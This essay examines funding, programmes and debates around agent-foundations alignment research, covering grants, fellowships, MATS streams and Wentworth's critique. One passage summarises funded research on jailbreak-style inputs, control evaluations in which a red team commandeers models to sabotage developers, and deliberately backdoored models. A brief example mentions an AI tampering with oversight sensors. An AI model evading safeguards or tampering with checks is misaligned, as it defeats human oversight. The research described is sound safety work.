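### A conference grant from Open Philanthropy

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, recommended $200,000 for ODYSSEY, the 2025 ILIAD conference. According to Good Ventures, the foundation behind many of Open Philanthropy's grants, the money went to Epistea, a Czech organisation. A third-party wiki lists a later, unconfirmed total of $326,630. With more than 100 people attending for five days, $200,000 comes to less than $2,000 per person. Whether anyone else contributed is unconfirmed.

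The grant came from the budget for "capacity building", which pays for activities such as training and events. Open Philanthropy's preferences in technical research were rather different. In 2025, it published a guide to 21 research areas it wanted to fund and starred its favourites. It marked some others with a dagger, which meant that proposals had to clear a high bar and that applicants with a choice should pick another area.

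The starred areas include:

- inputs that make a language model competently pursue a goal its developers tried to forbid
- tests of whether safeguards would stop a model that was secretly trying to sabotage its developers
- models that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave on certain inputs
- new ways to prevent a model's worst behaviour.

All four involve experiments on language models. The second shows why a funder might find such work easier to judge. One team designs a system in which AI models do useful tasks under supervision. Another team takes control of the models and tries to cause harm before the first team catches it. An applicant has to specify the tasks, the safeguards and what the attacking team may do. When the project ends, the funder can see how often the attacks succeeded. An applicant who wants to find a better definition of an agent can't promise anything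 comparable.

Open Philanthropy's reasons for the starred areas are also mainly about language models. It wanted to know how well current methods instil rules in advanced models, because failures would matter more as models became more capable. Someone who agrees with Altair that today's models don't show what he wants to understand would learn much less from such experiments.

Several of Open Philanthropy's other grants were larger than the one for ODYSSEY.

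| Recipient | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Epistea | ILIAD conference, 2025 | $200,000 |
| ARENA | Training in machine-learning engineering, July 2024 | about $318,000 |
| MATS | Research projects in the winter 2024–25 cohort | $660,000 |
| ARENA | Training in machine-learning engineering, January 2025 | about $1,037,000 |
| Timaeus | Operating expenses, over two grants | $1,557,000 |

The figures for MATS and Timaeus are from Open Philanthropy. The figures for ARENA are from the funder's text, as copied in Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator*. Longterm Wiki lists the 2024 ARENA grant on a separate page.

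These programmes differ in length and in the number of people they support, and MATS also supports some agent-foundations work, so the table can't be used to compare how much Open Philanthropy was willing to spend per person on each subject. The grants to Timaeus are the most interesting, because they show that Open Philanthropy would pay well over a million dollars for work that began in abstract mathematics. Its stated reason was that singular learning theory might explain how training data and architecture affect how a model generalises. Most people in agent foundations can't yet offer funders that kind of link to current AI, as theorists who study trained networks can.

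### The Alignment Project

The UK's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a fund that began in July 2025 with just over £15 million. Partners had raised the total to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, by the time the institute announced the first awards in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. ARIA is also a backer.

More than 800 people or teams applied, and the institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about one in 13 applicants. The maximum for a project was £1 million, according to CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation that also supports the fund. A single award of that size would exceed the combined known funding of Dovetail, AFFINE and the 2025 ILIAD conference, even if Dovetail received the most that ARIA allowed.

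The fund does support theory, in projects that draw on mathematics, learning theory, economics and other subjects. In one project, Dirk Bergemann, Stephen Morris and colleagues apply the economics of incentives and information to AI. They study, for example, what changes when a designer can decide what an agent remembers, a question that rarely arises in ordinary economics because people can't be made to forget on command. Another award went to LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. LawZero trains the checker to be as little like an agent as possible, to reduce any incentive to deceive.

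Both projects touch on questions about agency, but neither is clearly agent foundations, and it is unconfirmed whether any of the other awards support agent-foundations work. This matters for Iliad, which named the institute as a funder its research residents might apply to.

### AFFINE's appeals to donors

AFFINE asked for money publicly on Manifund, a website where donors pledge money to posted proposals. A project receives the pledges only if they reach a minimum and Manifund approves the project. In its first proposal, AFFINE estimated what different sums would pay for and how much of the full project's value each would achieve.

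| Total raised | What it would pay for | Share of full value |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | Preparation while larger funders decided | 6% |
| $180,000 | The month-long seminar | 44% |
| $240,000 | The seminar and a minimal year-long fellowship | 70% |
| $1,616,000 | The seminar and the full fellowship | 100% |

On these estimates, the $60,000 that separates the seminar from the smallest fellowship adds 26 percentage points, or about 4.3 for every $10,000. The last $1.4 million or so adds 30 points, or only about 0.2 for every $10,000.

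One commenter, Anton Makiievskyi, found this odd because he assumed the first $60,000 would fund only one fellow. The organiser, plex, replied that it would support perhaps three to seven, with very small stipends and rooms at the residence in Blackpool. He admitted that the programme would probably lose many of the best applicants on these terms, and that the estimates overstated what a very small budget could achieve.

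The public proposal also helped with private fundraising. AFFINE was already talking to a potential donor for the seminar, and hoped that comments from people who knew the field would help the donor decide. Several researchers, including Abram Demski, wrote in support. By 16 February 2026 a private funder had agreed to cover the seminar, whose budget was $179,520, or about $6,000 for each of the 30 participants.

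About a month after the seminar, AFFINE asked for funding again, this time to pay its three core organisers the minimum wage for two months while they planned the next event and raised money for it. Manifund shows that AFFINE received $10,000 and has withdrawn the money.

### One grantmaker's case for basic research

Manifund also lets some people, called regrantors, decide how to spend part of its money. One of them is Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS. In 2024 he gave $25,000 to PIBBSS and published his reasons in *Why I funded PIBBSS*.

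Kidd preferred MATS's mixture of basic and applied work to basic research alone, some of which he thought had a low chance of succeeding. But he was adding money to a field that already had MATS and the AI companies' laboratories, which mostly supported approaches that might work if alignment turned out to be fairly manageable. PIBBSS supported ideas that might matter if those approaches failed, or if powerful AI took longer to arrive than he expected. Large funders were also moving away from agent foundations, so he thought even a small grant was worth making.

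He also argued for more "Connectors", researchers who can link abstract theory to experiments and sometimes open up a new line of work. He thought they take years to develop and would ideally spend 12 to 24 months in a programme. MATS lasted ten weeks, with an optional four-month extension, and chose people to fit established mentors' projects. PIBBSS had a better record of helping academics from other fields develop their own ideas. His examples included Adam Shai's use of computational mechanics to study AI models and Martín Soto's work on updateless decision theory.

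The argument is sensible, but a funder can't use it to decide which theories to support. Kidd acknowledged that he didn't really know how to evaluate speculative basic research and would rather defer to experts. He hoped PIBBSS would provide that expertise, though he had doubts about how it chose its fellows.

Nora Ammann, who had led PIBBSS until that June, agreed with much of this, but after two years she was not entirely happy with the research PIBBSS had produced. She had seen many attractive theories lead nowhere because nothing forced their inventors to turn abstract ideas into predictions about a real system. Without such predictions, she argued, theorists can't easily tell what to work on next or whether they are making progress.

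She still wanted PIBBSS to start from theory, but she thought it should help develop very early ideas until there was some evidence for them, after which they could attract support elsewhere. She also wanted 10 to 15% of a cohort to do experimental machine learning, and would have started to worry if the share rose above 20%.

Lucas Teixeira, PIBBSS's research director, went further, saying he generally preferred quick tests on present-day AI to long periods of philosophy and mathematics. Another commenter, Adam Scholl, doubted that Darwin, Carnot or Shannon would have described their work that way. Teixeira replied that Carnot and Shannon had surely benefited from the industrial technology of their day. He added that PIBBSS shouldn't limit itself to his tastes, especially after MIRI moved away from research.

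This exchange helps explain why the funding shortage is hard to fix. Even people who had spent years supporting theory disagreed about how long it should go without evidence, and a funder with no view of its own has to choose which of them to believe.

### What a one-year grant leaves time for

When Dovetail advertised its 2025 fellowships, it described its ARIA grant as money for new team members "over the next year". The fellows began around November, so if the grant ran from August to August, recruitment took up about three months of the grant's year. A fellow who then needed three months to learn the field would have had about six months left for research. Dovetail could offer its June 2026 fellows only ten weeks in total, because the fellowship had to end when the funding did.

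ARIA was willing to fund longer projects, and gave Cross Compass, a company on the same list, £280,239 for two years. It isn't clear whether Dovetail asked for one year of funding or agreed to that in negotiation. But ARIA told applicants that it valued speed and that they should ask for a larger budget if this would let them finish sooner.

Hiring more people can help some projects, such as those that need to check a large amount of software. It works less well for training theorists, because each new person has to learn the field before they can contribute. Suppose £216,000 will pay either six fellows for a year or three fellows for two years, and each needs three months to learn the field. The six fellows would spend a total of 18 months learning it, and the three would spend nine.

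| | Six fellows for one year | Three fellows for two years |
|---|---|---|
| Total research time | 54 months | 63 months |
| Longest possible project | 9 months | 21 months |

The longer term gives only a sixth more research time, but it allows projects to last more than twice as long. Six shorter fellowships, however, give the leaders twice as many chances to find an exceptional fellow. Cifuentes finished his paper about three months after he joined, so he didn't need a two-year position to produce it. The best arrangement might be a short trial with money already set aside for the people who do well, similar to what Dovetail offered in 2025.

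Other programmes, such as the six-week residency run by PIBBSS and Iliad, expect a different funder to pay for the longer part. This lets them introduce many people to the field cheaply, but it works only if a later funder will support early-stage work, and Ammann described a gap in that funding. A researcher who has spent six weeks on a new subject will find it hard to compete for one of the Alignment Project's 60 places.

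Short grants also take up organisers' time. AFFINE planned to spend part of its two months on the minimum wage writing better funding pitches. If the next grant is equally short, the organisers will have to look for money again soon after the seminar ends.

Funders have a good reason to keep grants short, since they can stop paying for projects that aren't working. ARIA said it would consider adding funding if early results were promising. But a year of agent foundations may produce little that an outsider can assess. When Tsvi Benson-Tilsen recommended AFFINE to donors, he expected researchers to get some feedback during their training, but not much. Dovetail's first fellowship ended without a paper, so a funder who renews only visible successes would have had little reason to renew it. Yet Alfred Harwood, who took part in it, went on to lead the project that supported Cifuentes.

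## Growth or a small niche: the evidence and the arguments

A revival in agent foundations could mean more people and events, more results, or a larger share of alignment research. Any of these can happen without the others. If the number of people in the field doubled while the rest of alignment research grew tenfold, the field would be larger but would make up a smaller share of alignment research. A few established researchers could also prove important theorems without attracting any students.

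### Sixteen rounds in a year

| Programme | First year | Places per round | Length | Share on agent foundations | Confirmed output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dovetail's fellowship | 2024 | 4, later at least 7 | 10 weeks to a year | Nearly all | Posts, talks, one preprint |
| ILIAD | 2024 | About 120 in 2024 | About 5 days | A sixth to just over a quarter | Nine workshop papers from 2024, at least three from 2025 |
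| Agent Foundations at Carnegie Mellon | Probably 2023 | 30 to 40 | 5 days | Nearly all | None |
| Iliad Intensive | 2026 | 16 in April | 3 to 4 weeks | 5% to 21% | Course notes |
| Iliad Fellowship | 2026 | Unconfirmed | 11 to 14 weeks | Unconfirmed | None |
| AFFINE seminar | 2026 | 30 | 1 month | Large, but no exact figure | None, as the organisers expected |

Organisers announced two conferences, courses or fellowship cohorts for 2024, three for 2025 and 16 for 2026. The 2026 figure includes the winter residency that led to the Iliad Fellowship, and three programmes that have yet to begin. There is clearly some demand for places, since Iliad's first course had more than twice as many applicants as students.

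However, nearly all the growth comes from one organisation. Iliad or Gietelink Oldenziel was involved in all but one of the rounds in both 2024 and 2025, and all but two in 2026. The number of rounds run by everyone else rose from one a year to two, namely Dovetail's fellowship and AFFINE's seminar.

Most of the new rounds are also only partly about agent foundations. On the broadest count, the April Intensive spent four days on it, or 64 student-days for 16 students. A five-day meeting of 35 people in Pittsburgh comes to 175 person-days. If the other five Intensives of 2026 each had 35 students, the highest published figure, and kept the same timetable, all six would total about 760 student-days, or roughly three and a half years of full-time work for one person. The students would spend that time learning existing work, so it would add little research directly.

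Training places matter mainly if some of the students stay in the field. The clearest case is the physicist Alfred Harwood, who went from fellow to joint leader at Dovetail. For most of the others, there is no public record of whether they stayed. None of the programmes is confirmed to offer a research post longer than a year, so someone who wants to continue has to find a grant or a university job.

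### The same people several times over

Adding up the places in the table could count some people more than once. The two conferences and the Dovetail fellowship of 2025 had about 140 places in total, but if everyone from Pittsburgh and Dovetail also went to Berkeley, only about 100 people took part. Nobody has published attendance lists, so the true figure is unconfirmed. The overlap among organisers and mentors is easier to trace.

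| Person | Roles since 2024 |
|---|---|
| Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel | ILIAD; the Carnegie Mellon meetings; ILIAD's proceedings; Iliad's course notes |
| Abram Demski | Paper at ODYSSEY; mentor at AFFINE; mentor at MATS |
| Vanessa Kosoy | Announced speaker at ILIAD; mentor at AFFINE; senior editor of the alignment journal |
| Richard Ngo | Mentor at AFFINE; mentor at MATS |
| Alfred Harwood | Fellow, then joint leader, at Dovetail |

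The organisations overlap too. PrincInt hosts both Iliad and the journal, AFFINE's founder is a former PrincInt fellow, and Dovetail has its fellows read Iliad's course notes.

Some overlap between programmes is normal in a small subject, and it has advantages. Dovetail, for example, did not have to write its own textbook. The 16 students in London also still count as growth, even though their organisers run conferences as well. But the number of people who can supervise research has probably grown much more slowly than the number of programmes. The overlap also makes the growth fragile, because several programmes could stop if two or three people left.

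### Counting researchers and results

The best outside measure of the subject's size is Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, the third in a yearly series that sorts published work by research agenda. It estimates the number of full-time-equivalent researchers for most agendas. Agent foundations has its own entry but no estimate. The table compares agent foundations with some related agendas and with three that deal with trained networks.

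| Agenda | Full-time researchers | Outputs listed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | No estimate | 10 |
| Tiling | 1–10 | 4 |
| Natural abstractions | 1–10 | 10 |
| Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda | 3 | 6 |
| Formal theory of how powerful agents behave | 1–10 | 10 |
| How structure develops during training | 10–50 | 14 |
| Geometry of a network's representations | 10–50 | 13 |
| Monitoring concepts inside a model | 50–100 | 11 |

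The four neighbours add up to between 6 and 33 people, with some double counting. Together with agent foundations, the entries contain 23 names but 19 different people, because Demski, Sam Eisenstat, John Wentworth and David Lorell each appear twice. The lists are samples, but they suggest a community of a few dozen researchers at most. By contrast, Arb Research puts the teams that adjust AI companies' models after their initial training at more than 500 people "in some sense".

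The agenda on structure during training draws on singular learning theory, and some researchers in the geometry agenda use computational mechanics. Both theories are also regular subjects at ILIAD. If the estimates are roughly right, each of these agendas may well employ more people than all of agent foundations. This supports the sceptical view that theoretical alignment is growing mainly where it is applied to real networks. However, the estimated ranges overlap, and a single year's figures can't show which part is growing faster.

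Five of the eight people listed under agent foundations are Alex Altair and his first four fellows. Dovetail may therefore make up a large part of the field, or it may be easier to find because it publishes its members' names and posts. The list is incomplete, since it omits Cole Wyeth, who wrote or co-wrote four of the ten outputs, including a paper with Marcus Hutter on how AIXI-like agents fail when they are part of their own world. Arb spent only about two hours on each entry and says its list mostly captures work that people can already write papers about, so it probably undercounts agent foundations, where much of the work is working out what to write papers about.

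Only two of the ten outputs, Altair's essay on method and his retrospective on the fellowship, clearly come from one of the new programmes, and neither contains a theorem. Santiago Cifuentes's preprint came out a few months later and is still the only confirmed research paper from any of the fellowships. Demski's ODYSSEY paper is also a real result, but he was already working on self-modification at MIRI. The conference gave him reviewers and an audience for work he had already started. Most of the stronger technical work on Arb's lists, such as Wentworth and Lorell's on natural latents, did not start in the new programmes either.

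It is too early to call this a failure. Four of the six programmes held their first confirmed round, or their best-documented one, within the past year, and the students in Iliad's courses were never supposed to write papers. But any claim that agent foundations has revived as a source of results has to rest mainly on work by people who were already in the field.

### One stream at MATS

MATS covers most kinds of alignment research, so the places it gives to agent foundations roughly indicate the subject's share of the field. In summer 2024, MATS had about 90 fellows and 40 mentors. A year later it had 98 fellows and 57 mentors, according to MATS's *Summer 2025*. MATS's *Summer 2026* announced 120 fellows and 100 mentors, the most so far.

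Demski's is the only agent foundations stream that MATS describes for that round or for the one that began on 28 September. His fellows study when people can justifiably trust AI systems. This autumn, his stream is one of seven in the theory track, which also covers explaining neural networks, singular learning theory and the welfare of AI systems. MATS doesn't give the number of places in each stream, but Demski offers every fellow an hour a week one-on-one as well as a two-hour group meeting, so he probably can't take many. Five fellows would be about 4% of a round of 120.

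A few other fellows come close to the subject. MATS (2025) lists nine posters on "Agency" from summer 2025, and perhaps three would fit in at the Carnegie Mellon meetings. Su Lee works towards a mathematical theory of agency that applies at any scale. Tom Ringstrom shows how learning agents could plan with decision theories other than the usual maximisation of expected value. Sandy Tanwisuth looks at simplifying a description of the world without losing how much better one action is than the others. Most of the remaining six are about language models. Tim Chan, for example, turned a question from acausal trade into an experiment on how well models that can't communicate predict each other.

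MATS has changed its balance between subjects before, but it did not say it was doing so to expand agent foundations. According to *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, 52% of that winter's presentations featured interpretability. A year later, MATS deliberately reduced interpretability's share and took on more work in evaluating and supervising AI systems.

None of this proves that agent foundations' share has fallen, because there is no comparable count from 2024. But MATS alone grew by a third in two years, so agent foundations would have needed similar growth in researchers, not just in courses, to keep up. Of the three claims, the claim that its share has risen has the least support.

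### Wentworth's postmortem

In *The Field of AI Alignment* (December 2024), Wentworth argues that few people work on the hard problems in alignment because something keeps them away, not because the problems have little to offer. He takes it as given that most of the field works on easy problems that are unlikely to decide whether humanity survives, and tries to explain why. He compares researchers to a drunk man who lost his keys in the park but looks under a streetlight because he can see there.

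His main explanation is selection. In his example, Alice and Bob are new to the field, and each has a few months to work on a problem. Alice chooses eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows. She learns why it is hard, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves into governance. Bob chooses debate and soon has some small results, so he stays and funders keep paying him. If this happens often enough, most of the field will end up working on easy problems, whether or not they are useful. He thinks AI companies select in a similar way, because a chief executive who wants to build powerful AI quickly will favour the theory of safety that allows it.

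He also thinks people flinch from hard problems before they have properly tried them. Carol, who is working on the same problem as Alice, notices that an AI could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it, and wonders whether she could do without reliable feedback. She can't see where to begin, so within seconds she returns to an easier version, and if someone argues her out of her reason for doing so, she will find another.

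Wentworth proposes recruiting people who can see where to begin. In his experience these are mostly physicists, and he gives the crowd at ILIAD as an example. He puts the necessary level at roughly "physics postdoc", although he has only an undergraduate degree. He blames the shortage of such people on recruitment through university clubs for effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. He doubts that training can replace years of technical study, and wants the newcomers to form a mostly separate community with its own venues.

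Iliad has since followed much of this advice in choosing its students, but it has not separated them from the rest of the field. Debate, which Bob chose because it was easy, has been on ILIAD's list of topics since 2025.

The selection argument is a good reason not to judge agent foundations by its size. Alice would leave a problem that takes ten years to solve, and she would also leave one that can't be solved, so we can't infer from the lack of people which kind agent foundations is working on. Wentworth accepts that, on this model, the easy problems could be the right ones. To show that the hard ones are worth more people, he needs examples of researchers making progress on them. He says many people at ILIAD were doing so, but he doesn't describe any of their results.

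### The replies to Wentworth

Gietelink Oldenziel, whose conference Wentworth had praised, was uncomfortable with the compliment. He wrote that month that a lot of mainstream work is valuable, including debate and experiments on how networks learn, and that dismissing it would make it harder to win support for agent foundations. He thinks theory is neglected and may be crucial, but accepts that it may come too late or fail while more ordinary methods succeed, and that if it works, it will be by engaging with ordinary AI systems. He quoted Adam Shai, who uses computational mechanics to study language models. Shai thinks critics of the mainstream should show they can do better, because otherwise they may settle into being outsiders who talk about interesting things and make no progress.

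One commenter replied that the more useful question is where the next researcher would do the most good. That person may do more good in theory even if mainstream research is valuable. This is probably the best argument for expanding agent foundations, because it doesn't assume that other people's work is worthless. It does assume that someone can supervise the new researcher, and the overlap among mentors suggests that supervisors are scarce.

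Kosoy thought Wentworth had left out part of the history. In a comment under *The Field of AI Alignment*, she wrote that any serious approach to alignment depends on the broad goals of agent foundations, but that MIRI had claimed the subject as its own and then all but declared defeat. Many people concluded that every approach of that kind was doomed. If she is right, the field is small partly because MIRI lost hope, and new programmes with other leaders could change its reputation even before they produce results.

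About a year later, two reviewers on LessWrong revisited *The Field of AI Alignment*. One thought it did more harm than good, partly because the field was growing every year, "including many agent foundations approaches". This reviewer gave no figures, and the claim of growth fits the number of events much better than the number of papers. The reviewer also argued that much of what Wentworth calls looking under the streetlight is a sensible preference for solvable problems, and that Wentworth was wrong about the technical background of MATS fellows. The reviewer cited Leo Gao's point that most work in many fields is poor while a few people still do good work. On that view, a few dozen capable people in agent foundations might be enough.

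The other reviewer found much of the essay insightful but disagreed that alignment research has to confront one big problem, arguing that researchers with well-developed taste can do great work by following their curiosity. AFFINE's organisers and Ngo had much the same disagreement over whom to admit.

### Is there enough time?

Iliad introduced its three extra fellowships by saying "Timelines are short", meaning that very powerful AI may arrive soon, and argued that people should therefore join the field as early as possible. MIRI's leaders also thought time was short, but concluded that they should stop funding this kind of research.

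Timing helps explain how both views could be reasonable. Iliad's December fellows will finish on 5 March 2027 with a research proposal. If a funder took four months to approve it and then paid for 6 to 24 months of work, the range Iliad hoped for when it planned the residency, the project would begin in July 2027 and end between January 2028 and July 2029. Arb Research lists the dates that leaders of three AI companies have given for fully automated AI research: mid-2027, March 2028, and some time from 2028 to 2035. A December fellow would have hardly started by the earliest of these dates, but would have years to build on the results before the latest.

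Urgency is a good reason to train people only if they can do something useful in the time left. A mathematician who learns singular learning theory can join a team already studying trained networks and may contribute within months, while one who wants a better definition of an agent may need several years. Iliad's argument from urgency therefore supports its courses and fellowships as a whole better than it supports the part devoted to agent foundations.

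Some critics doubt that theory will matter, however much time there is. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an older essay, points out that nearly all progress in deep learning came from experiments, intuition and "dumb hacks", and predicts that alignment will come about in the same way. The essay criticises ARC's mathematical work on explaining neural networks. Most agent foundations work is further from real systems, so the objection would apply to it even more strongly. The prediction is a reasonable guess about methods that only have to work on models people can test, but it is less convincing for systems that people cannot safely test, which are what Altair and AFFINE's organisers worry about.

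Some researchers have recently begun to think that existing methods may be enough. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his job in AI safety last December because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work. In January, David Dalrymple, a programme director at ARIA, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment research makes no further progress. The article itself is less optimistic. But ARIA funds Dovetail's fellowship, and money for basic theory may become harder to find if more people at such funders come to think the danger is small.

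People who think alignment is hard and powerful AI is close tend to say there is no time for agent foundations, while people who think alignment is fairly easy say it isn't needed. The case for it is strongest if alignment is hard and powerful AI is still many years away. Nobody can rule this out, and the possibility was one of Ryan Kidd's reasons for funding PIBBSS. Even a donor who considers it unlikely has reason to spend something on agent foundations, though not necessarily a large share of the total.

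AI systems might speed up the research itself. Demski's remark to AFFINE's organisers about Claude suggests this, but it is one researcher's impression, and nobody has measured how much faster he or anyone else in the subject now works. AI may also help more with some parts of the work than others. MATS tells applicants to its theory track that finding the right formalisation "is itself part of the work", and a system that is good at proofs can't do much until somebody has decided what to prove. It could still save time by working out a definition's odd consequences, such as Cifuentes's result about agents that see nothing, even if people had to choose the next definition.
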